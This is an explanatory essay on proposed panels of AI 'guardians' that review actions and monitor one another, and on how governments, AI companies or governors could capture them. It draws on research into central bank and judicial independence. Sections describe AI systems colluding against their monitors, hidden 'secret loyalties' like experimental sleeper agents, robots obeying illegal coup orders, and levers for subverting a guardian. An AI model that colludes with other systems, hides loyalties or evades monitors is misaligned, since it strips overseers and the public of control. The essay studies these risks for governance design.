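# Who would appoint, fund, train and retire independent AI guardians, and how they could be captured

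## What is a plural guardian arrangement, and what would it mean to capture one?

A plural guardian arrangement is a proposed safeguard against people losing control of advanced artificial intelligence, or of the institutions that AI comes to run. Several AI systems would review consequential actions before they take effect and would monitor one another. A different body would govern each system, and a fixed rule would combine their judgments into one decision. The idea borrows from constitutions that divide power among a legislature, an executive and courts so that no single office can act unopposed.

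Such an arrangement has never been built, so no one knows from experience whether a government, an AI company or the arrangement's own managers would make it serve their own purposes. There is a long record of human institutions that were meant to be independent, a short record of AI systems in tests and in public roles, and a good deal of reasoning from one to the other. That reasoning can fail because a judge has a career, colleagues and perhaps a conscience, while an AI system has a supplier who can retrain it.

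### The worry behind the idea

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly, without any rebellion. Most writing about loss of control instead imagines an AI system that deceives its makers and then suddenly seizes power. The paper starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. It calls this "alignment", a word that AI researchers normally use for a system that does what its designers or users intend. People keep their institutions aligned partly through explicit acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also stay aligned implicitly, because they run on human labour and thought. In the United States, workers' pay has made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A state that depends on its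 citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and more or less content.

That reason weakens if AI replaces human labour. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits gains little from representing its citizens. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind a rival that lets machines decide. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can also spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. All of this can happen while every AI system does what its user asks, because the users are firms that want lower costs and ministries that want faster decisions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

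This argument is about the future, and its weakest point is the implicit channel. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the channel's importance is hard to recognise because no one has ever seen a society without it. They may underestimate how well courts and elections would hold up without economic leverage.

Some smaller parts of the argument do have support. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) models an AI assistant that works for one user while a second person shares the same environment, and finds that the assistant can reduce the second person's influence over what happens next without malicious intent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites studies in which safety training and shared objectives did not prevent bad behaviour by groups of AI agents, though it notes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. *Who's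 in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, expects the competition to begin with people working alone losing out to people working with AI assistants, and suggests that the values in the joint output might already differ from those that people would have expressed unaided.

Formal authority could survive all of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal power to shut down an AI system but has no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

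### Why a guardian would itself need a check

If obedience to users can add up to a loss of collective control, something must be able to stop a user. Suppose a minister tells the ministry's AI agent to dismiss the members of the electoral commission. An obedient agent would issue the dismissals, but a guardian would stop them on behalf of everyone with an interest in the next election being fair.

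*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI systems must remain under direct human control, never independent of their operators, and should owe people the duties that a professional adviser owes a client, including loyalty and openness about what they are doing. On that view, a guardian overruling its operator would already be a small loss of control.

The objection is serious, but it leaves open *which* human has control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, shows why that matters. In one of its illustrative scenarios, an army under time pressure replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority when they conflict. In some circumstances the robots will therefore carry out illegal orders, including orders that enable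 a coup, while a human remains in direct control throughout. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that a government's control can grow at the expense of the people's.

But a guardian only moves this problem to whoever decides what counts as a threat to collective control and trains the system accordingly. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's built-in rules coerce the people who use it, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that defined the rules. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, and perfectly obedient to human goals, would give its controllers more power than any human can plausibly be trusted with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an AI system could in principle undermine human control because someone designed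 or instructed it to.

The case for having several guardians is that a single one with a veto over changes in public authority would be well worth capturing. Whoever controlled it could block a lawful handover of power. If officials had come to treat its approval as proof of legality, they could also push through an unlawful one.

### Who has proposed what

Eric Drexler makes the most developed technical argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he answers the familiar objection that clever AI systems set to check one another would collude. He replies that designers can choose conditions under which collusion fails. Collusion is easier when there are few actors, when only some of them need to take part, and when they share a history and objectives. It is also easier when they can communicate freely, face repeated decisions, see one another's moves, and all know that these conditions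 hold. Collusion becomes fragile when there are many dissimilar systems with narrow channels between them, when decisions are one-off, and when a single defection would defeat the plot.

Drexler describes a setting in which AI systems propose plans, criticise them and monitor how other systems carry them out, while people make the choices with AI advice. He focuses on how to get reliable answers from systems that nobody fully trusts, and does not discuss who appoints the critics or who pays for them.

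A bolder version exists only as a speculative sketch in online discussion. Several very capable systems, built by different organisations with different architectures and separate training, would continuously audit one another, and significant actions would need agreement among them. No single system would have to be perfectly aligned so long as the systems did not all fail together. The sketch includes several good objections. The systems might coordinate without communicating, by responding to the same economic signals and the same predictable human reactions. When the systems disagreed, people would have to settle the matter, though the systems may argue better than people do. A power to shut down other AI systems might provoke pre-emptive strikes. The sketch does not identify the organisations or their funders.

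Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, come at the matter from constitutional law. They treat certain AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside the people, the state and private enterprise, and want each of the four to be able to check the others. Among their suggested devices are:

- oversight bodies with subpoena power, meaning the legal power to compel evidence
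- publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that the state and the public do not depend entirely on company systems
- open-source, public and private AI development in competition with one another
- expiry dates on any AI system's authority to make decisions

Several of these would be useful parts of a guardian arrangement. But the framework separates AI from everyone else and does not set out how one AI would restrain another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that new oversight institutions could create a regulatory process for companies or AI systems to capture, and they leave designing accountability in detail to future work.

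*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, divides power by function. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, software carries out the tasks, and a branch under human control adjudicates. Programs on a blockchain stop each branch from taking over another's job, and human principals set the top-level policy. This is closer to the classical separation of powers than to a panel of guardians, in which several systems would do the same job and be useful only to the extent that they did it independently.

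Forethought's proposal comes closest to specifying who would choose the guardians. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. Its detailed rules cover military AI and require that, if one supplier has secretly subverted its products, those products alone not be enough for a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that having several suppliers offers no protection if all of them use AI from a single project to design or pilot their systems, because that project could subvert them all. Elsewhere they suggest that rival projects' systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings, which is a small-scale version of the guardian idea.

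Procurement at least settles who appoints and funds the guardians, since the government does both. But the same authors name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A supplier's contract offers some protection because the government cannot rewrite the terms of service on its own, but the government can usually choose another supplier.

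There may also be few independent systems to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in those services could hit many companies at once. Market share is a poor measure of who could build a guardian, but a panel of five guardians from five different developers would need at least two developers other than these three.

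AI companies' arrangements for checking themselves look rudimentary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the companies' published safety policies for any structural separation between those who assess risks and those who make the decisions, and found that most companies had documented none. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for a commitment to independent internal audit, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 got 25% each. These scores cover only written commitments. In August 2026 an article in Fortune (2026) complained that the companies building the most powerful models still evaluate their own safety and decide which failures the public hears about. Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies, but they are people, and nobody has set up a panel of AI guardians to oversee the companies or a government.

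### Five guardians

In a hypothetical country, AI agents carry out much of the work of government. The law requires five guardians to review any action by an AI agent that would change who holds public authority, such as dismissing an election official or transferring command of autonomous weapons. At least three guardians must approve the action before it takes effect.

A *guardian* here is an AI system with authority to review, halt or report actions that could weaken human control over institutions or over AI. Its *governors* are the people or body legally responsible for it. Its *charter* is the legal text that sets its mandate, powers and funding, and the rules for selecting and removing it. Its *operator* runs it day to day and controls its instructions, data, tools and computing power. The governors and operator may be the same body or separate ones, as when a public commission is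 legally responsible for a guardian that a company runs in its own data centre.

Under this voting rule, someone who controls three of the five guardians can approve anything, and can also block anything, because the other two cannot reach three votes. Someone who controls two can do neither alone, but can do either if one honest guardian votes the wrong way by mistake. How much more protection five guardians give than one depends on whether they can fail separately.

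The panel does not look especially robust by Drexler's conditions. Collusion is easier because the panel has few members, three of them are enough for a successful plot, and they decide similar questions repeatedly, probably in public. The remaining protections are that the guardians differ from one another, that they cannot talk freely, and that an honest one can report what it sees. Much therefore depends on who builds and runs the guardians.

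An outsider can influence a guardian through five *levers*.

| Lever | What its holder decides | How it could serve a minister who wants the election officials gone |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which AI system becomes a guardian, and who governs it | Pick a system that tends to defer to the executive |
| Funding | The budget, including money for computing power | Cut computing power until the guardian can only skim each case |
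| Training and operation | What the system learns, and its daily instructions and tools | Add an instruction that treats emergency decrees as routine |
| Retirement | When to replace the system or switch it off | Replace the guardian soon after an unwelcome refusal |
| Access to information | Which records and logs reach the guardian | Describe the dismissals as an ordinary staffing change |

An overseer is *captured* when it persistently serves the interest of a party that influences it instead of its mandate. For example, a guardian is captured if it keeps misreading cases in a minister's favour because the minister's allies wrote its instructions, whereas a single misreading is just an error. Capture can begin before an AI system is deployed, if someone builds in the bias during training.

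The *government* is the most obvious captor, since it may hold the budget and the power of appointment, and the guardians exist partly to restrain it. Forethought's scenarios also suggest a motive. Civil servants and soldiers can refuse an order or expose it. A leader who replaces them with loyal AI systems no longer faces that check, but would still face the guardians, and so would have a reason to capture them.

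An *AI company* could capture a guardian less visibly. It may supply the base model, the general-purpose system from which developers make a specialised one, and know far more about that model than any inspector does. Forethought particularly fears a secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the public while advancing the interests of, for example, the company's chief executive. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of concealment in "sleeper agents", experimental AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The idea that a guardian's secret loyalty could survive inspection and a change of government is an extrapolation from those experiments.

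A guardian's own governors are the easiest captors to overlook, because their control is lawful. Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets their rules, much as courts interpret statutes, and warns that full deference could allow the committee to stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly awarded itself the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would probably ignore it, but an AI system trained to follow the committee's every interpretation would carry out such a ruling. Someone therefore has to hold the governors accountable too.

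A charter that forbids all of this gives a guardian *legal independence*, which is protection from outside influence written into law or a charter. *Actual independence* is how far an overseer decides without outside influence in practice. One of the five guardians might have governors whom nobody can dismiss without cause and a charter that bars every minister from instructing it. But if a company whose largest customer is the government writes that guardian's software updates, the charter may be entirely accurate and still be a poor guide to how the guardian will decide.

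## Do legal guarantees keep central banks, courts and regulators independent?

The difference between an institution's legal independence and its independence in practice is easiest to measure at central banks, which set short-term interest rates and control how much money a country creates. Nearly every country has a central bank, most have laws limiting what ministers can tell it to do, and inflation gives a rough idea of whether it was free to do its job. Courts and regulators have similar protections, but there is no comparable statistic for how well those protections work.

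### Why a government would tie its own hands

Governments made central banks independent largely because people didn't believe their promises to keep inflation low. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. That tempts a government to promise low inflation and then allow more. Workers and firms expect this and set higher wages and prices, so the country ends up with more inflation and no additional jobs.

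Kenneth Rogoff's answer, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), was to hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A simplified version of the model fits in a few lines. Output differs from its normal level by

y = π − πᵉ + s

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and s is a shock such as a bad harvest. The government would like output to be k above normal. It chooses inflation to minimise

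cπ² + (y − k)²

where c measures how much it dislikes inflation compared with missing its output target. People know all this when they form their expectations. The result is

π = k/c − s/(1 + c)

Shocks average out to zero, so inflation averages k/c, while output is on average no higher than normal.

Suppose the government wants output 2% above normal and has a c of 0.5. Inflation then averages 4%. A central banker with a c of 2 would lower it to 1% without reducing average output, but would do less to cushion output against shocks. A shock that would cut output by 3% if nobody responded cuts it by 1% under the government and by 2% under the banker. Rogoff concluded that the central banker should care more about inflation than society does, but not about inflation alone.

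For this to work, the banker must want something different from the government, since a banker who shared the government's preferences would produce the same 4% inflation however secure the job. The government must also be unable to overrule or dismiss the banker when it next wants a boom, and the law is supposed to ensure this.

### How to score a law

In an early study, the economists Alesina and Summers compared sixteen mostly rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, as Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel recalled in a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. But studies from that period mostly rated independence by what the law said, and only in industrial countries.

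Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, covered up to 72 countries, 51 of them developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored each central bank's charter on 16 items, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). They deliberately ignored how the law was applied so that they could measure practice separately.

The items fall into four groups. The table gives each group's weight and West Germany's and Argentina's scores for the 1980s. The group scores are calculated from the item scores and weights that Cukierman and colleagues published.

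| Group of items | Weight | West Germany | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor: term, appointment, dismissal, other offices | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Policy: who makes it, who wins a dispute, role in the government's budget | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Objectives: how prominent price stability is | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Overall index | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

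West Germany's score for its governor is an example. The legal term was over eight years, which scores 1.00. The bank's board, the executive and the legislature shared the appointment, which scores 0.75. The charter had no provision for dismissing the governor (1.00) and no rule against the governor holding another government office (0.00). These four scores average 0.69, and that average makes up a fifth of the overall index. West Germany's overall score, the weighted sum of all the groups, also happens to be 0.69, and it was the highest of any country.

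The lending limits make up half the index because a central bank that must lend to the government ends up creating money to pay for the government's deficits. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, though weighting the items equally gave similar results.

In the objectives group, a bank gets full marks if its charter makes price stability the main goal and lets the bank prevail over the government in a conflict. It gets fewer marks if the charter also mentions full employment, though a bank with two goals may be just as free from ministers' control as a bank with one. So part of the index measures how strongly the law favours low inflation, which is closer to Rogoff's idea of a banker with particular preferences than to independence in the ordinary sense.

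### What the laws were worth

Developing and industrial countries gave their central banks about the same legal protection, but practice was very different. The median score for legal protection was 0.33 in one group and 0.34 in the other.

The charter of Argentina's central bank gave the governor a four-year term and allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, which is close to for-cause removal. By tradition, however, governors always offered to resign when the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. This broke no law, and from 1950 to 1989 governors lasted about a year on average. In the 1980s Argentina's money lost roughly three-quarters of its purchasing power in an average year.

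Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. If governors change more often than governments, ministers get frequent chances to pick someone agreeable, and an incumbent has little reason to oppose them. They guessed that the danger begins somewhere between one change every five years and one every four, because elections are usually at least four years apart. The term length set by law was a poor guide to how long governors actually served. Together with the decade, it explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

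The economists tested which measure tracked inflation by running regressions in which each observation was one country in one decade. They measured inflation as the share of money's purchasing power lost in a year, so that a few hyperinflations would not dominate the results. If prices double within a year, the loss is 50%.

Among industrial countries, those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from Belgium's independence score of 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 would reduce the yearly loss of purchasing power by about 3 percentage points. That is a fairly large effect, since money in these countries typically lost between 2% and 9% of its value each year in the 1980s. In developing countries, inflation had no detectable relation to legal independence but was strongly related to how often central bank governors were replaced. One extra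 change of governor every four years was associated with a further loss of about 7 percentage points of purchasing power a year.

The limits on lending accounted for the result in industrial countries. The rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives made no significant contribution. The effect seems to have come from a concrete ban on something the government wanted from the bank. But the regressions could not separate the 16 items very well, because there were only 79 observations from industrial countries and charters that were strong on one item were often strong on others.

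A third measure came from a questionnaire asking specialists in 23 countries how central banks worked in practice. It again rated central banks in industrial countries as much more independent than others. The questionnaire results, the legal index and the turnover rate were only weakly related, which suggests that each measures something the others miss, or that all three are noisy.

Turnover is a flawed measure of independence because a governor who always does what the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years, less often than any other country in the sample, and had the highest inflation of any industrial country. The measure can also miss cases where a government appoints someone with a reputation for independence and then uses up that reputation. Cukierman and colleagues thought this had happened to Arthur Burns, who ran the US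 Federal Reserve for much of the 1970s.

Their article opens with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box to stop himself and Toad from eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box. They concluded that many developing countries had built good boxes, but that some "either break or undo the lock when they are hungry".

### Thirty years of further tests

Economists have since studied the question extensively and found that, overall, legal independence is associated with somewhat lower inflation. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) combined 59 studies and found clear publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print results showing an effect, but a genuine effect remained after correcting for it. It is less clear how robust that effect is. The published abstract attributes differences between studies to factors other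 than the choice of index, whereas the working-paper version describes the result for rich countries as sensitive to both the index and the period.

*Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Uegaki, 2015) pooled 282 estimates and found that greater independence went with lower inflation both in former communist countries and elsewhere. A recent survey, *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026), reports that most new studies of *changes* in the law find the same relation. Such studies are more informative than comparisons between countries because they compare a country with its own past. The finding that laws had no effect in developing countries may therefore have been too pessimistic, or true mainly of the decades before 1990.

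The laws protecting central bank independence have kept getting stronger. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, extended a more detailed index to 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The QoG Institute, which distributes an earlier edition of the data, says the index covers 42 criteria, compared with 16 for Cukierman and colleagues. Romelli counted 370 reforms and found that the trend towards more independence had survived both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. According to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, the reforms after 2016 raised independence in 35 cases and lowered it in 7.

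Politicians still pressed central banks over much of the same period. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, used regular country reports from two business-information firms to record whether governments reportedly pressed 118 central banks in each quarter since 2010, and whether the banks gave in. About 39% of the banks came under pressure at least once by 2019. In a typical quarter 6% did, but the share reached 14% in early 2019, the highest in the data. In over 90% of cases, the government wanted looser monetary policy.

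Legal independence was almost unrelated to how often central banks faced political pressure. Turkey's central bank scored about 0.9 on an index of legal independence, higher than roughly nine in ten others, yet it faced pressure in 60% of quarters and gave in more often than any other bank. The one small exception was in lower-income countries, where Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* found slightly less pressure on legally independent banks. This is nearly the reverse of the older result that the law mattered only in rich countries.

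A central bank can resist political pressure, so pressure alone doesn't show that the bank has been captured. Binder found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure even when the bank had reportedly resisted, perhaps because people no longer trusted it to keep resisting. The data might also show no pressure on a thoroughly captured bank, because a minister has no need to pressure a governor who already agrees.

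Politicians can get around legal guarantees of independence without changing the law, and they sometimes adapt when the law is strengthened. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, in *Independent Central Banks*, found that appointments of governors became more politically motivated over the decades in which countries were strengthening their laws, especially after major reforms meant to keep politics out. Ministers may be substituting one form of control for another, since who the governor is matters much more to them once they can no longer give the governor orders. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* argues that a populist government willing to accept the consequences of a public fight can often win concessions from a legally independent bank without changing its legal status. Public pressure from populist governments was associated with lower interest rates and higher inflation,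 while pressure from other governments was not.

Other governments eventually rewrite the law. In 2010 Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, began drawing on the central bank's reserves to pay for government spending. The governor, Martín Redrado, resigned and a more compliant successor took over. Two years later the government changed the bank's charter so that it could borrow the reserves it wanted. The bank had lost much of its independence in practice before its score on the legal index changed. Legal protections can also be weakened while governors stay in office. The title of a brief by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, refers to "legal erosion without governor dismissals", which would not show up in a count of departing governors.

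### Does the law do the work?

Countries with independent central banks may have low inflation because their voters dislike inflation, or because their politicians generally obey the law. Either could produce both a strong central bank charter and stable prices, even if the charter had no effect on inflation. The US Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this among the main objections to the research on central bank independence, noting that a desire for economic stability could lead a country to make its central bank independent.

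Cukierman and colleagues tested another explanation for the link between turnover and inflation, that high inflation causes governors to lose their jobs. They re-estimated the link using information from the previous decade, which later inflation cannot have influenced, and found that it became stronger. Turnover in one decade also predicted inflation in the next, and inflation predicted later turnover about as clearly, so each seems to contribute to the other. These tests make it less likely that inflation alone explains the turnover, but they do little to rule out a third cause, such as weak political institutions that persist for decades and produce both.

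Cukierman and colleagues defended their legal index mostly by arguing that charters change too rarely for inflation to be driving them. Romelli weakens that defence in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, which finds that reforms tend to follow high inflation, a move towards democracy or a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Inflation could fall after any of these even without the reform. A country that reforms at the peak of an inflation crisis will usually see inflation fall afterwards whatever is in its new charter, and a country that borrows from the Fund has often agreed to cut its deficit too.

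The collapse of communism in Europe provided something closer to an experiment. New governments wrote central bank laws almost from scratch, often granting more legal independence than rich countries had in the 1980s, and before their courts and ministries had much of a tradition of respecting such laws. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti examined 26 of these countries in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* and found no relation between legal independence and inflation during the early stages of economic liberalisation. Governments were freeing prices and whole industries were closing, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect. Still, we would expect this result if central bank laws need other institutions to enforce them.

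An analysis of 37 advanced economies, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025), found that the overall quality of a country's institutions was consistently associated with good economic performance, while central bank independence had no significant effect. The analysis covers the calm decades before 2008, when inflation varied little between these countries, so there was little difference to explain. Japan had low inflation without an independent central bank. Its bank scored just 0.18 for independence in the 1980s, but inflation averaged 3% because the finance ministry, which influenced the bank, was firmly opposed to inflation.

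On balance, the law probably helps, mainly by making interference slower and more visible in places where that already hurts politicians. The evidence that the law alone can restrain a determined government is weak. Rogoff took a similar view in a 2019 passage reproduced in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, writing that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking".

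### Judges and regulators

Research on courts has found a similar gap. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt, 2003) scored the independence of countries' highest courts in two ways, one based on legal rules and the other on practice. The practice score included how long judges actually served, whether governments had removed any of them early, whether their pay kept up with inflation, and whether the rest of the state carried out their rulings. Across 57 countries, independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth, while independence in law was not. Growth is an indirect test of whether a court is free, and richer or better-run countries may find it easier to leave judges alone. The comparison is still informative, because the legal rules alone would not have revealed the relation.

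James Melton and Tom Ginsburg took up the more direct question of which protections make judges independent in practice, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), where "de jure" means "in law". They considered six things that a constitution can contain:

- a declaration that the courts are independent
- tenure for life
- an appointment process that no single politician controls
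- a difficult procedure for removing a judge
- a short list of permitted grounds for removal
- protection against pay cuts

They found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and that these worked in combination. That makes sense, since a government that picks all the judges has little need to sack them, and a careful appointment process is of little use if the government can dismiss the judges it selects.

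Officials may be more likely to stay independent if politicians cannot legally dismiss them over policy and no single branch of government controls their appointment. But these two protections don't guarantee independence, as central banks partly illustrate. In the 1980s, Argentina's charter protected the central bank governor from dismissal over policy but left the appointment to the executive. Turkey's governor had both protections and a five-year term, yet Turkish governors lasted two and a half years on average in that decade.

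The evidence on regulators is more favourable to legal guarantees. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) that agencies with more independence in law also tended to be more independent of politicians in practice. The same doubt about causation applies, because a government that already intends to leave a regulator alone has no reason to oppose a law guaranteeing its independence.

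All of this concerns independence from *politicians*, including the central bank index, where only one of the 16 items, on who may borrow from the bank, deals with private firms. A regulator might score highly and still share much of the industry's outlook, perhaps because its staff came from the industry. Measuring the independence of a guardian that had to resist an AI company as well as a government would require a different index, and nobody has tested one.

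### What a guardian could borrow from this

A guardian's charter could be scored on, for example, who appoints the governors, on what grounds anyone may remove them, who can change the guardian's instructions, and who decides how much computing power it gets. The record of central banks suggests treating the score as a measure of what the drafters intended. It also suggests, less firmly, that concrete bans are worth more than general declarations. A breach of "No minister may alter a guardian's instructions while it is reviewing a case" would be much easier to show than a breach of "The guardian shall be independent", because, as with a ban on lending to the treasury, an objector could point to a specific event.

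Rogoff's argument partly applies to AI guardians. A guardian that weighs dangers exactly as the government does would approve whatever the government wanted, so its developers would have to make it more wary of concentrated power than ministers are. Rogoff's model also implies that too much wariness does harm. If a flood cuts off half the country during election week, the government may have good reasons to postpone the vote in some districts and put troops under a temporary command. A very wary guardian would refuse measures that most citizens would accept. As with the central banker, the best level of caution lies between the government's own and absolute caution. No one can calculate that level for a guardian, because there is no equivalent of the simple trade-off between inflation and output.

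A central bank's performance is easier to judge than an AI guardian's would be. Price stability is a narrow goal, and statisticians publish inflation figures every month. If a central bank becomes too lax about inflation, the public can usually tell within a year or two. There is no comparable measure of "preserving human control". A guardian could approve fifty transfers of authority, each defensible at the time, and outsiders might disagree for years about whether it had been doing its job. Its charter could instead set tests that are easy to check, such as whether elections take place on time and whether a human can overrule any AI agent. Those tests would help against a coup, but they would do little about the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections continue but matter less.

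Governments' motives for creating central banks and AI guardians differ too. In Rogoff's model, the government gains from giving up control of monetary policy because it gets lower inflation with the same average output. A cabinet that expects to lose office might also see a benefit in guardians, since they would restrain its successors as well. A leader who intends to stay in power permanently has no such reason to want them, and guardians exist chiefly to stop such leaders.

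Counting how often someone replaces or retrains a guardian would be a weaker test of independence than governor turnover. Governor turnover can be compared with the electoral cycle, but developers revise AI systems every few months for good reasons, such as fixing security flaws. A high count would therefore prove little, and a guardian that nobody ever updated might still lack independence, like the Icelandic governor. It would be more useful to count only changes made soon after an unwelcome decision. For that, the charter would have to oblige the operator to publish every change to the model, its instructions and its tools, with the date. Everyone could see that Redrado had left the Argentine central bank, but a retrained guardian could start deciding differently overnight while keeping the same name and place on the panel.

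## Who would select each guardian?

The easiest time to influence a guardian is before it starts work, because the public sees only an ordinary appointment. Melton and Ginsburg found that selection rules were among the few protections for judges that made a difference.

Someone would choose each guardian's human governors, and someone, perhaps those governors, would choose its AI system. Countries have tried many ways of choosing people for similar posts, and politicians have found ways around most of them.

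### Presidents and staggered terms

The US president nominates federal judges, members of the Federal Reserve's Board and members of most regulatory commissions, and a simple majority of the Senate confirms them. The president is the most likely to capture these bodies, and only has to nominate sympathetic people while the president's party controls the Senate. Senators sometimes reject a nominee over a scandal or obvious unfitness, but seldom for agreeing with their own party's president.

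Staggered terms are meant to slow this down. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, and one term expires at the end of January in every even-numbered year. Presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, so seats come up roughly one, three, five and seven years later. If everyone serves a full term, a one-term president fills two seats and a two-term president fills four. That is a majority, but it arrives only in the president's last year. More generally, a leader who stays Y years can fill about

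Y × N / T

seats on a board with N seats and evenly spaced terms of T years. For the Federal Reserve and an eight-year presidency, this is 8 × 7 / 14 = 4.

Board members often leave early, though. If they stayed seven years on average, about one seat would open each year, and a president could appoint four members in a first term. By mid-2014, five and a half years into his presidency, Barack Obama had appointed all five sitting members, and the other two seats were empty. A member can also time a resignation so that a like-minded president names the successor.

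Neal Devins and David Lewis found in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008) that presidents could usually expect a majority from their own party on US regulatory commissions well before the end of a first term. The wait tended to lengthen as the parties grew further apart, because commissioners from the other party had more reason to stay until their terms ran out. Many of these commissions cap one party's share of the seats at a bare majority, which is still enough to win every vote.

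Suppose a different person governed each of the five guardians. Limiting an eight-year leader to two appointments would require the governors' terms to expire four years apart, so each term would last twenty years. A person could serve that long, but an AI system would be obsolete long before then, and each replacement would require a new selection that staggered terms would not delay. Staggered terms therefore make sense for the governors but offer little protection against whoever picks the software.

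### Splitting the choice

Under Italy's constitution, the president of the republic appoints five of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges, parliament elects five, and the country's senior judges elect five, so none of the three can choose a majority. Each Constitutional Court judge serves nine years and cannot serve again.

A captor would therefore look for an appointer who can influence another. In Italy that is parliament, which also elects the president, together with regional delegates. A coalition that dominated parliament for long enough could shape ten of the fifteen appointments. This would be slow, because the president serves seven years and parliament can elect judges only with a majority of at least three-fifths. Similarly, if five bodies each chose one guardian, the protection would depend on whether the same party or company had strong influence over three of them.

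In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the sixteen judges on the Federal Constitutional Court, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes. A government with a narrow majority cannot fill the court with loyalists, so the larger parties take turns nominating candidates. Those parties could still capture the court by acting together. They might disagree about taxes but all prefer judges who go easy on rules that disadvantage new parties.

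A supermajority also lets a minority block appointments. In July 2025 the Bundestag, Germany's lower chamber, called off a vote on three judges after members of the governing coalition turned against one of them. It filled the seats only in September. One seat on Italy's court stayed empty from November 2023 to February 2025. Empty seats would be a particular problem for the five guardians because an action needs three approvals. If two seats were empty, all three remaining guardians would have to agree, so a captor could block every action by controlling just one of them.

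A simple majority in parliament can also change Germany's two-thirds rule, because the rule is in an ordinary statute. When parliament wrote the court's size and its judges' terms into the constitution in 2024, it left the voting rule out.

Judicial commissions are standing bodies that select judges, and their members are usually a mixture of judges, lawyers and the public. A government can try to capture the courts by taking control of the commission. Judges hold fifteen of the twenty-five seats on Poland's National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for the courts. Other judges used to elect those fifteen, but in December 2017 the governing party passed a law that gave the choice to the lower house of parliament, where it had a majority. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that courts staffed through the new Council did not qualify as a "tribunal established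 by law".

Keeping politicians out carries a different risk, that members of a profession will choose people like themselves. A commission of AI experts would have to draw its members from a fairly small field, where many people have worked for one of the leading companies or hope to.

### Trustees who choose their own successors

The members of a self-renewing board choose their own successors, so no politicians or commission need to appoint them. The best-documented example in AI is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Trust doesn't review AI agents' actions as a guardian would, but its trustees have the same difficulty a guardian's governors would have in staying independent of the organisation that created their positions.

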